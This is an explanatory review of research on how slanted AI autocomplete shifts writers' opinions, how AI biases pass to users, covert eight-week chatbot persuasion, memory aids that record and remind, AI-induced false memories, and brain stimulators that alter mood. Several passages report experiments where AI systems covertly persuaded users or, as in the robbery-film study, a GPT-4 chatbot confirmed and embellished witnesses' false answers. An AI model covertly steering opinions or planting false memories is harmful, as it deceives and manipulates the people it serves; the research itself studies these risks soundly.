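In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. One group wrote alone. Another wrote with a GPT-3.5 assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A further group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without the assistant. The survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide its purpose.

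On a five-point scale from no to yes, people who had used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than the control group did. Reading the list had a weaker effect. About 30 per cent of those who had the assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions also shifted.

People who accept nothing are not a random sample. In the 2023 experiment, writers who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably leaned against testing from the start, and comparing them with the whole control group would understate the shift.

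The second experiment had 1,097 participants, whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, made suggestions that leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant who had typed "In my view" saw a completion arguing that the death penalty should be illegal because it is cruel and unusual punishment. Participants' opinions moved towards the position its suggestions favoured, while the control group's stayed the same. Many people have firm views on these issues, so the effect isn't confined to topics like social media.

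Some participants read a warning about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others learned of it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. This matters because a notice is the easiest remedy to add, and many chatbots already carry one. But a general warning doesn't identify which sentences are slanted, and roughly three-quarters of the people who used the assistants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Sterling Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that a warning might have to appear beside the suggestion itself.

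### What writers do with a suggestion

Some of the same researchers studied the writing process. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

Writers normally begin by searching their memory for something to say. The interviewees started this way too, but a suggestion appeared as soon as they stopped to think, and they read it. One trained writer typed fast to keep the suggestions from appearing. Most people began asking whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is easier than asking what they thought. Suggestions passed this test easily, since people can agree with many sentences they would never have thought of writing. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical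 suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

The logs fit this account. Writers with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but needed only about 7.5 per cent less time, apparently because they spent so much time reading suggestions. The topics of the suggestions also turned up in the posts. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6 per cent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 per cent of the text that people wrote with it. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a writer would mention it by 3.97, so a topic that would otherwise appear in a fifth of posts would appear in about half. The odds that writers would mention the topic in words they typed themselves still rose by a factor of 1.65.

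These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence. It continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone who started a sentence about addiction would receive suggestions about addiction. The comparison between the two assistants is more reliable because writers were randomly assigned to one or the other. The two groups did write about different things.

Participants could be influenced even by suggestions they rejected. One participant who disliked the favourable suggestions began to argue against them, and so wrote about topics the assistant had raised. Similarly, if the assistant suggested thanking the landlord for his patience, the tenant might write a paragraph on why he deserves no thanks, when she had meant to write about the boiler.

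### Why writing might move an opinion

Jakesch and colleagues doubted that the assistants had shifted opinion only by making good arguments, because posts leaned the assistant's way from the first sentence instead of drifting towards it. The weaker effect of the list in the later experiment also counts against that explanation. Williams-Ceci offered Dolan three others, each starting from what people had written.

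People can relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against a belief, by adjusting that belief. According to self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour, so someone who has just written four sentences in favour of testing concludes that they support it. In biased scanning, writing on one side of an issue brings that side's arguments to mind, and those arguments are still the easiest to recall when the writer takes the survey.

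The experiments did not set out to choose between these, but the explanations do make different predictions.

| Explanation | Who should shift most | What should reduce the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | People with a firm view who wrote against it and felt free not to | An excuse, such as a rule that half the text must come from the software |
| Self-perception | People without a settled view | Marking the assistant's words, so that the text is weaker evidence of what the writer thinks |
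| Biased scanning | People who saw the most one-sided suggestions, accepted or not | Listing arguments for the other side before the survey |

Biased scanning most easily explains the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, since they had still read the arguments. Dissonance and self-perception could also explain it, because those people may have written about the assistant's topics in their own words. The failure of the warnings counts slightly against both of these explanations, because someone who knows the assistant was biased has an excuse for what they wrote and a reason not to treat it as evidence of their own opinion.

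Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude from the comparison with the list that the assistant changes people's views partly by getting them to put biased views into their own writing. That is plausible, but a list is also easier to skim than a phrase that appears mid-sentence as one writes, so the two groups may have differed in how closely they read the suggestions as well as in what they wrote. A cleaner test would be to show another group the same phrases at the same moments, with the accept key disabled.

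The right design depends on why suggested text changes the writer's views. If the cause is self-perception, showing the assistant's words in a different colour might be enough. If the cause is biased scanning, the colour would do little, and a designer would have to make sure that the writer also saw something from the other side.

### Sameness and the sense of ownership

Suggested text can change a writer in ways that a survey about testing or fracking would not detect. Bhat and colleagues review earlier work in which predictive text made people's language more predictable, shortened their sentences, encouraged stock phrases, and, when the suggestions were cheerful, made the writing more positive. A 2025 study they cite, by Dhruv Agarwal, Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, reports that suggestions pulled writing towards Western styles at the expense of cultural nuance. In Bhat and colleagues'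 own data, people with an assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people without one. Some of that narrowing follows from the study's design, because each assistant's suggestions supported only one side.

Writing can become more uniform without any one writer losing something they valued. Many people would be glad of a standard phrase in a letter about a boiler. But the expressions that are lost are those to which the model assigns a low probability, much as a speech decoder's errors occur in the sentences its user seldom says.

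Writers notice to some extent when text stops being theirs. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025) summarises studies in which people felt less ownership the less they wrote themselves, and in which suggestions of whole paragraphs improved the writing but made it feel less like their own. Carrera and colleagues also interviewed 18 writers who had each used one of three systems that had the same functions but were presented as a conversational partner, a set of tools or a kind of magic. The writers variously based their claim to ownership on the text's style, its ideas or the effort they had put in.

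Writers can feel that a text is their own even when some of its ideas came from an assistant, which may be why the experiments found so little awareness of influence. Participants in Bhat and colleagues' study reworded suggestions to sound like themselves and generally kept the idea. As one put it, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." They felt in full control because they could delete anything, although they had no control over which ideas the assistant offered. A writer's sense of ownership is therefore a poor guide to whether their opinion has shifted, since rewording can restore that sense while the borrowed idea stays in the text. The experiments don't settle the philosophical question of whether an opinion acquired this way is still the writer's own.

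### Bias that grows as it passes between people and machines

Researchers deliberately built the biases into the assistants in these experiments. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how a bias might arise and grow without anyone intending it.

Researchers showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sad, but people called 53 per cent of them sad. They then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new arrays as sad. When they trained the same program on correct answers, it was 96 per cent accurate, so the bias came from the training data.

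The program exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. Suppose the answers were random except that 53 per cent of them were "sad". A program that always guessed "sad" would match 53 per cent of them, while one that guessed "sad" 53 per cent of the time would match only about half. Glickman and Sharot trained a program on answers like these, and it called every array sad. The speech decoder in the earlier example turned "bills" into "pills" for a similar reason.

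A new group of people then judged arrays of faces with the program that had learned from human answers. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the program's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the program, they called 49.9 per cent of arrays sad. By the last block of trials, 61 per cent of their first answers were "sad", so they had learned the program's bias and were not merely copying its answers. People who saw other people's answers instead of the program's showed no such change.

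Part of the difference came from what participants believed about their partner. They changed their answer in about a third of disagreements when they thought the partner was an AI, whether or not it was, and in 11 to 17 per cent when they thought it was a person.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after its advice stops. Participants classified images of tissue as healthy or affected by an invented disease, according to whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A simulated AI gave advice that was right for 50 of the 60 images and always wrong for the ten with one mix of colours. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with the advice misclassified 2.21 of these ten images on average, compared with 0.69 for those without it. In the second, with 199 people, participants then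 classified 25 images without advice, and those who had worked with the AI kept making its errors. This test came immediately after the first set of images, and nobody had medical knowledge of the disease because it was invented. A doctor working with a familiar disease might be better at resisting the AI's errors or stop repeating them sooner.

This kind of influence can also be useful. When Glickman and Sharot gave people an accurate program for judging the direction of moving dots, people's own estimates improved. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that AI advice slanted towards gender stereotypes strengthened those stereotypes in users' choices, while advice slanted the other way reversed them. The dot task has a correct answer, so we can tell whether the AI made people better or worse at it, but there is no such standard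 for how firmly the tenant should want her boiler repaired.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The autocomplete experiments measured opinions soon after people finished writing, and nobody yet knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with use. A recent field experiment is a reason not to assume that it grows. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

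Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) had described the same gap a week earlier, with strong effects in studies but no evidence of them in the outside world.

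Writing a single social media post with a slanted assistant shifted people's opinions about six times as much, in standard deviations, as eight weeks with the covert chatbot. The topics and questions differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

The most likely reason is a difference in exposure. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that persuasion requires a person to receive a message as well as accept it. Everyone in a laboratory study receives the message, but in ordinary use a person may go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy to a chatbot. An average shift of 0.034 could therefore mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in ten moved by 0.34 and the rest not at all.

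The open conversation had other advantages. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) attributes AI's persuasive advantage largely to the amount of information it can deliver quickly, and a covert remark in a chat about something else can carry little. People may also resist a machine less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants argued back less, and changed their minds more, when they believed they were talking to an AI, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it.

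An autocomplete phrase of 24 words can't hold much information either, yet it had an effect. The phrase appears while the writer is composing a statement of their own opinion, whereas people using the covert chatbot were reading someone else's. The chatbot also argued against each person's existing view, while a slanted assistant will agree with some of its users. The longer interval in the chatbot study may also have allowed effects to fade, although not all effects of AI persuasion fade quickly. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days.

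These results suggest that whether an influence is covert matters less than how much relevant material a person attends to and whether they are forming a view as they do so. Warnings did not weaken the autocomplete effect, and the open conversation had a far larger effect than the covert one.

That is only partly reassuring for embedded systems. The chatbot could influence people only when its topic came up, but a writing assistant is present whatever its user writes about. The tenant may never write about fracking, but in each letter to her landlord, her employer or her brother, she is deciding what to ask for. The experiments measured opinions on public issues, so they are indirect evidence about these wishes, which may be less settled and therefore easier to change. A trial like the eight-week one, with a slanted assistant in people's ordinary email and questions about what they want from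 the people they write to, would be a much better test.

### What an unbiased suggestion could be

Bhat and colleagues doubt that the obvious remedy, an assistant without a slant, exists, since even models that seem neutral have political and moral leanings, and any assistant has to choose which examples and framings to offer. It is also unclear what "without a slant" would mean.

An assistant that offered each side equally often might still sway its users. In the social media experiment, the control group wrote critical sentences more often than favourable ones, 38 per cent to 28, so an even split might make people more favourable than they would have been alone. Someone would also have to decide what the sides are, and many questions have more than two.

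An assistant could instead reflect what people write without help. One that showed critical and favourable sentences in the ratio 38 to 28 would meet this standard. One that always showed the single most probable sentence would show a critical one every time, for the same reason that Glickman and Sharot's program called every face sad. Even the first assistant would give each writer the views of people in general, and its makers would have to keep collecting text from people who had not used it.

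Suggestions could also match the individual writer. This sounds the most respectful, but users would be least likely to notice anything wrong, since people in the 2023 experiment were a third as likely to see a slant when they agreed with it. The tenant, whose old letters were meek, would get more meek suggestions.

One could also judge the assistant by its results, and call it unbiased if people end up with the opinions they would have had without it. A company could check this by switching the assistant off for a random sample of users and comparing them with the rest. But this would measure only the average effect, which would be zero if the assistant made half its users firmer and the other half equally meeker.

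Suggested text can influence a writer even when the assistant is unbiased. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the tenant sees a firm sentence or an apologetic one. The assistant favors neither tone, but if she hasn't made up her mind, the coin flip may determine how she complains. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Random selection is neither, because it gives her no reasons and involves no deception, yet she can inspect only the sentence she was shown.

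Designers can reduce how much suggestions influence writers, as well as how biased the suggestions are. Bhat and colleagues recommend showing suggestions within the text only when the writer's direction is already clear, moving anything that might change the topic or stance to a sidebar, and offering alternatives instead of a single polished sentence. If the tenant saw the firm and apologetic versions side by side, she would at least know she had a choice. The advice depends on the software detecting whether she has decided what to say, which is hard to judge from half a sentence.

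Users can also protect themselves by writing first. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea is his. This takes a fluent typist a few minutes, but the man with ALS managed only six or seven words a minute without his prosthesis, so an unaided first draft of a short letter would take him most of an hour.

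## How memory aids change what their user remembers

A writer can guard against an assistant's influence by writing down her own view before it suggests one. People who need help remembering can't protect themselves this way, because the aid supplies what they have already lost. Such aids include experimental implants that stimulate the brain while a memory forms, and software that records conversations and later retrieves parts of them.

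### Implants that strengthen a memory as it forms

The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, helps turn experiences into memories. One part of it, CA3, sends signals to a neighbouring part, CA1. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a prosthesis that imitates this signalling. The researchers worked with patients who had epilepsy and whose doctors had already put electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures began.

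1. The patient sees an image, waits a few seconds and picks it out from several others, while the electrodes record cells in CA3 and CA1.
2. From the trials that the patient got right, the researchers fit a model that predicts how CA1 cells will fire from how CA3 cells are firing.
3. In a later session, as each new image appears, the model calculates the CA1 firing that goes with successful remembering, and the device delivers this pattern to CA1 as weak electrical pulses.

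Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that eight patients' performance rose by 37 per cent on the immediate task and by 35 per cent when they had to recognise images seen up to 75 minutes earlier. These are relative gains, so a patient who would have recognised 60 images out of 100 would recognise about 81.

Four years later, the same laboratories reported on 24 stimulated patients in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022). The twelve with impaired memory recognised 61.9 per cent of images without stimulation and 75.5 per cent with it, while the twelve with normal memory went from 76.1 to 83.0 per cent. With random patterns, or patterns meant for another type of image, the impaired group recognised 56.4 per cent, so the benefit seems to depend on the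 pattern and not just on the current. These figures overstate the benefit a little, because the researchers left out pictures of buildings, for which one version of the stimulation always made memory worse. The patients also came from the same pool as in 2018, so the study is a weak replication.

Neither study's main model contained any information about what the patient was looking at. In a follow-up to the 2018 paper, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen memory for particular kinds of content. They used each of 14 patients' own recordings to derive fixed stimulation patterns for animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles, then delivered, for example, the animal pattern when the patient saw an animal. Out of 67 combinations of patient and category, memory improved significantly in nine and worsened in five. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance would produce about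 three significant results among 67, and each patient saw only six or seven images per category with the matching pattern. The improvements clustered in patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Five of these six patients improved in at least one category. But in this group, patterns for the wrong category helped as often as they harmed, so the patterns were less specific than the researchers had intended.

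Stimulating a different area at the right moment may also improve recall. Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, analysed data from 50 patients who learned lists of words while a device stimulated the left temporal cortex. When the device stimulated only when it detected signs that the brain was storing a word badly, recall rose by 12.4 per cent on average, though it fell in some patients. Stimulation at random moments had no reliable effect.

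None of these patients went home with an implant. In their review of the field, *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that no one has yet established whether the 2018 result holds for larger groups and other tasks.

If it does, someone will have to decide what the device should strengthen. Roeder and She's team give the examples of a child's name, which has personal value, and whether the stove is still on, which is urgent. Robert Hampson, who led the 2018 study, hopes to help people remember where they live or what their grandchildren look like. An implant of this kind acts while something is happening, before anyone knows whether the patient will be glad to remember it. Acting whenever the brain stores badly is the right rule for a list of words, but on an ordinary day the brain may be storing little because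 little is worth remembering, as on a dull bus ride.

### Software that records and reminds

Recall software is much closer to everyday use. *Memoro* (Zulfikar, Chan and Maes, 2024) describes a headset that transcribes what its wearer and their companions say. The software keeps the last 75 characters as the current context and files older text in blocks. It stores each block with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When the wearer presses a button and asks a question, the software finds the ten blocks closest in meaning to the question and the current context, and a language model composes an answer from them. A second pass shortens the answer, for example from "Her name is Sarah" to "Sarah", and the wearer hears the result through the headset.

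The wearer can also press the button without asking anything. If she has just said that she bought eggs and bread but still needs something else, the model guesses the question, searches the records and supplies "bananas".

Twenty people aged 18 to 32 tried the headset after learning details about fictional characters. They rated their confidence in their recall at 43 out of 100 without help, 80 when they asked questions aloud and 77 when the software guessed the question. But the software answered wrongly 23.5 per cent of the time in the guessing mode, compared with 6.7 per cent for spoken questions. Half of the participants still liked the guessing mode best. All the participants were young, had heard the details a few minutes earlier and could notice a wrong answer, whereas someone with Alzheimer's disease would remember less to check it against.

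A second version adds reminders that the wearer hasn't requested. According to *Memoro*, an MIT Media Lab project page, it picks out commitments from the wearer's own speech, reminds the wearer of them and summarises each day's conversations. Ten people aged 60 to 86 wore it for ten days. The page reports that they first saw continuous recording as intrusive but came to see it as "integral". They may have learned how useful it was or got used to being recorded.

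*REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious design, a memory assistant for phones and browsers. The assistant records speech with consent, works out who said what, and keeps only passages containing something the user may need later, such as a task, an appointment, an instruction, a name, a decision or the place where someone put an object. It discards greetings and acknowledgements. It would keep a brother's request for a call on Thursday, but might well discard the part of the conversation where he sounded lonely.

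To find a record, REMORA ranks the candidates in several ways: by shared words, by similar meaning, by links to the people or things in the question, and by how recent or nearby they are. It then adds up a score for each record:

score = sum of 1 / (60 + rank), over every list that includes the record

Suppose a user asks her memory aid what her brother said about selling their mother's house. A conversation from last year ranks first by meaning but appears in no other list, so it scores 1/61, or about 0.016. Yesterday's quarrel ranks fifth by wording, fifth by meaning and second by recency, so it scores 1/65 + 1/65 + 1/62, or about 0.047. The quarrel therefore ranks higher overall, which is sensible if she wants the latest news but less so if she is trying to recall how he has generally felt.

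REMORA speaks unasked only if the conversation implies a clear question, the search finds evidence, and the reminder neither repeats what someone has just said nor reveals another person's words aloud. Its answers must come from the retrieved records and link to the original conversation. If no record supports an answer, it must say the memory is not available. Jawaid and colleagues insist on this because people will act on an invented memory as if it were true. The rule currently relies on a language model following instructions, which they admit is weaker than a fixed threshold in the search itself.

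### Memories of things that did not happen

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that a question can alter a memory. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people who watched a filmed car accident gave different estimates of the cars' speed depending on which verb the question used, such as "hit" or "smashed". Loftus has since helped test whether AI makes such memory errors more likely.

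*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 200 people watched a silent film of an armed robbery, two and a half minutes long. A control group went straight to the memory test. The rest first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though they had come on foot. One group answered in a written survey, another answered to a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which the researchers had told to confirm wrong answers and elaborate on them. The table gives the share of the five false details that participants later reported as true.

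| Before the test | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People who used the GPT-4 chatbot made more errors than the control group, but the gap shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16 in a week because the control group's errors increased. The test itself may have contributed to that increase, since it asked about the false details too.

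Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high with the GPT-4 chatbot as in the control group. This overstates the difference in confidence, because part of it reflects the higher rate of false memories in the chatbot group. Anyone who reported a false detail scored at least 1 for confidence, yet the control group averaged 0.475, so the averages must include zeros for people with no false memories.

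One participant was unsure whether any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported a tattoo. A commercial memory aid would not be instructed to mislead, but it would have real records, so its user would have more reason to defer to it, even when it is wrong.

Pictures can also change what people remember. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed 200 people 24 images, then gave them an unrelated task. Participants then saw either the same images again, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions. Those who saw videos of edited images reported 2.05 times as many false memories as those who saw the originals again. The pictures weren't from the participants' own lives, so the size of the effect may be different for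 personal photos. But phones can already remove strangers from photos or combine the best faces from several shots, and people may look at the result for years after forgetting that they edited it.

### How true memories can change a wish

REMORA's rules are a good defence against invented memories, but they don't stop an aid from misleading its user by selecting among genuine records. For example, a nurse who is thinking of leaving her job might use an aid that surfaces only pleasant memories of work. In a typical month, four pleasant moments and six unpleasant ones matter to her. Each pleasant moment counts as +1 and each unpleasant one as −1.

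1. Without help she recalls about half of each, two pleasant and three unpleasant. The average is (2 − 3) / 5 = −0.2, the same as for the whole month, and she wants to leave.
2. The aid reminds her of all four pleasant moments. She still recalls the three unpleasant ones by herself, so the average becomes (4 − 3) / 7, or about +0.14. The job now seems slightly better than not.
3. Recalling something makes it easier to recall again. The pleasant moments start coming to mind unprompted, while the others fade. If two unpleasant ones drop out, the average is (4 − 1) / 5 = +0.6.
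4. She decides to stay. The software logs that she welcomed its reminders and sends more like them.

The nurse can check every reminder against the original recording and find nothing wrong. If the company measures success by how seldom people dismiss a reminder, unpleasant reminders will gradually disappear, even if nobody intends that.

The example is invented, and people don't make real decisions by averaging. One humiliation by a manager may be a better reason to leave than forty good lunches are to stay. But the autocomplete experiments give some support to the central step, since having one side's material in mind may have been enough to shift an opinion.

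It is harder to say what the aid should do instead. The nurse's unaided memory isn't a neutral standard, because it is selective too. If she tended to dwell on bad days, an aid that reminded her of good ones might correct her picture of the job. Showing pleasant and unpleasant moments in their true proportion, four to six, would avoid the flattery, but it would also regularly remind her of bad moments on evenings when she wasn't deciding anything. A more modest remedy is to tell her how much the aid has left out, for example that it recorded ten relevant moments this month and showed her four. She could then ask for the others before deciding.

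### A widow who asks for fewer reminders

Ruth is 68 and uses a recall aid because her memory has begun to fail. Her husband, Martin, died in March, but the aid still brings him up several times a day because he is in most of its recordings. In May, she tells it to remind her of him less. How the aid should respond depends on what it is meant to serve.

| Target | What the aid does | What this costs |
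|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Keeps Martin as prominent as he was in the life it recorded | It refuses her request and hurts her with facts she already knows |
| Usefulness for present goals | Drops the prompt to collect his prescription and keeps the deadline for his pension form | He comes up only as paperwork |
| Wellbeing | Mentions him when this seems likely to help her | Somebody has to decide what helps, and whether to judge by tonight or by next year |
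| Her stated wish to forget | Sends fewer reminders | She may miss things she would later have wanted, and has fewer occasions to change her mind |

If accuracy means only that each reminder is true, it is less demanding than it appears in the table. The aid could mention Martin hourly or never and still be accurate. Accuracy would then constrain how the aid answers Ruth's questions, but not when it interrupts her.

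Wellbeing is the most attractive target and the easiest to get wrong. An aid that judged its success by Ruth's mood in the evening might learn to play Martin's jokes and leave out the argument they had the week before he died. It might even animate a photograph of him. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe people on TikTok using AI to do this with photographs of dead relatives, and suggest that it may blur the line between real and fabricated memories. Ruth could end up taking comfort in memories of a marriage slightly different from the one she had.

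Ruth's own request therefore seems the best guide to what the aid should raise unasked, while accuracy should govern its answers when she asks. The pension deadline can be an exception if she agrees. She asked for fewer reminders, not for none or for deletion. Deleting a record in REMORA also removes its summary, its links and every citation to it, which is what someone who wants privacy needs. Muting gives Ruth the quiet she asked for and keeps the recordings for November, when she may want to hear his voice.

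The aid ought to check at some point whether she still wants fewer reminders of Martin, but asking would itself remind her of him. It could ask her in May to choose a date for the check. She may also forget that she made the request, and wonder in August why the aid never mentions her husband. It should then be able to tell her that she asked for this, and when.

### Whether people should edit their memories

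Muting reminders is a mild way to change what someone remembers. Stronger ways have medical uses. Chan and colleagues suggest that chatbots might reduce the impact of painful memories in people with post-traumatic stress disorder, or even induce positive false ones, though only after extensive ethical consideration. Pataranutaporn and colleagues mention editing a photograph so that a gloomy day looks sunny. These uses would rely on much the same methods that misled the witnesses.

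One argument for allowing such changes is that they could relieve suffering. A person who relives an assault every night gains little from remembering it accurately. People also already manage their memories, by putting photographs in a drawer or avoiding a street, and few would say they need permission. And since the brain partly reconstructs a memory with each recall, there is no perfect original to preserve.

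Opponents reply that a person can be wrong about their own life in ways that matter even if they feel better. In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the US President's Council on Bioethics worried that drugs that might dull painful memories would let people feel at ease with things that ought to trouble them, and that society would lose something if witnesses to atrocities numbed their memories. The law professor Adam Kolber answered in *Therapeutic Forgetting* (2006) that such concerns do not justify broad restrictions. Others object that edited memories would break up a person's narrative identity, the story that makes sense of their life.

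These objections are strongest against planting a false memory, because the person then has no way to find out that it is false. They are weaker against dulling the pain of a true memory, and weaker still against muting Ruth's reminders, since she chose to mute them and can reverse that choice. If an aid muted them without telling her, the recordings would survive but she would have no reason to look for them.

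Ruth's choice can also affect other people. If Martin's sister suspects that the hospital made a mistake, the recordings of his last week may be the best evidence she has, which gives Ruth a reason to keep them but not to listen to them.

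## How brain implants have changed patients' personalities and wishes

Ruth's memory aid changes what comes to her mind, but she can still decide later whether she likes the change. A brain stimulator can also alter the mood and judgement its user would rely on to decide that. Most of the evidence comes from people with Parkinson's disease and people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with severe OCD have frightening thoughts they can't dismiss and feel driven to repeat acts such as washing or checking, sometimes for nearly all their waking hours.

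### A clear mind or a working body

A brain stimulator made a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease manic three years after it was implanted. Its electrodes were in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure where the part involved in movement lies close to parts involved in emotion. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself and ran up serious debts. A mood-stabilising drug did not help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his insight returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that relieved those symptoms without making him manic.

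*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a patient with a brain implant who had two options. He could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off, lucid but bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward with it on, manic but reasonably mobile. His doctors considered him competent to decide while the stimulation was off. He chose the psychiatric ward, and they had him legally committed there.

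His satisfaction at any one moment could not have settled the matter. Someone who is manic may be pleased with his treatment however much it harms him, so his doctors would have had little reason to trust his request if he had made it only under stimulation. They had more reason to trust it because he made it with the stimulator off. But he could not leave his bed in that state, and dread of staying there may have strongly influenced his choice. Granting his request also meant that nobody would treat his later requests as competent unless the doctors switched the stimulator off and asked him again.

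### Elevated mood, and who notices it

Few patients face such a stark choice, but milder changes of mood are fairly common. Published estimates suggest that 4 to 15 per cent of Parkinson's patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus develop mania or its milder form, hypomania, often in the first three months after surgery. Clinicians who reviewed the records of 82 Parkinson's patients found elevated mood in nine, or 11 per cent. The rate among all patients may be lower, because psychiatrists tend to see those with the worst symptoms and the review left out some people who had the surgery.

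For one of the nine, a 73-year-old man, the timing strongly suggests that the current caused the change in his behavior. About 15 minutes after a clinician raised the voltage from 2.7 to 3.5 volts, he went from calm to agitated and very talkative, and he calmed down when the clinician lowered it. When they tried the higher setting again two weeks later, he paced around the office and waved his arms as if conducting an orchestra until the clinician lowered the voltage.

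Two other patients turned up the current themselves. One, a 47-year-old man, did so before exercise and became impulsive and irritable for ten or fifteen minutes. The other, a 73-year-old man, had at one point spent ten to twelve hours a day reading about Parkinson's disease online, believing he was going to solve it. His clinicians reduced the current, which left his movement poorly controlled, so he raised it and began talking fast again. A device that learned from how these men used their controls would infer that they preferred more current. They probably wanted to move better, but you can't tell from a log of their adjustments whether they also wanted the mood that came with the extra current.

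Some patients don't notice that stimulation has changed their mood. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two patients who moved far better after surgery and had no complaints, while their families reported harmful behaviour. Changing the stimulator's settings ended the hypomania and kept the improvement in movement. Both patients had been satisfied with settings that were worse for them than an available alternative, so a stimulator that adjusted only when they complained would have kept those settings.

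In a study of 40 people with Parkinson's disease, the patients had become more impulsive and more self-centred three months after implant surgery. Their relatives described them as less thoughtful and more likely to act on the spur of the moment, but the patients reported no such change. *Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017) cites the study as a reason for caution about self-assessment and compares the patients' experience to drunkenness, which seldom seems a problem to the person who is drunk.

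### How happy a patient may ask to be

In the German city of Tübingen, a 33-year-old man with OCD and severe anxiety needed a new battery for his stimulator. He had had it for several years, with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the brain's reward system. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him at each one to rate his happiness and anxiety out of ten. The figures below come from Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*

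| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety | The patient's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 | Little effect |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 | Somewhat better |
| 3 volts | Near normal | Near normal | An acceptable compromise |
| 4 volts | 10 | None | "Like being high on drugs" |
| 5 volts | Ecstasy, almost out of control | 7 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" |

The two agreed on 3 volts, which would also avoid draining a $5,000 battery too quickly. The next day the man asked Synofzik to turn it up before he went home, because he felt he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that people should leave room for their mood to rise and fall with events. The man gave in and agreed to come back for check-ups, but soon stopped attending. He may have been content or found another doctor, so his absence doesn't show whether he came to accept the decision.

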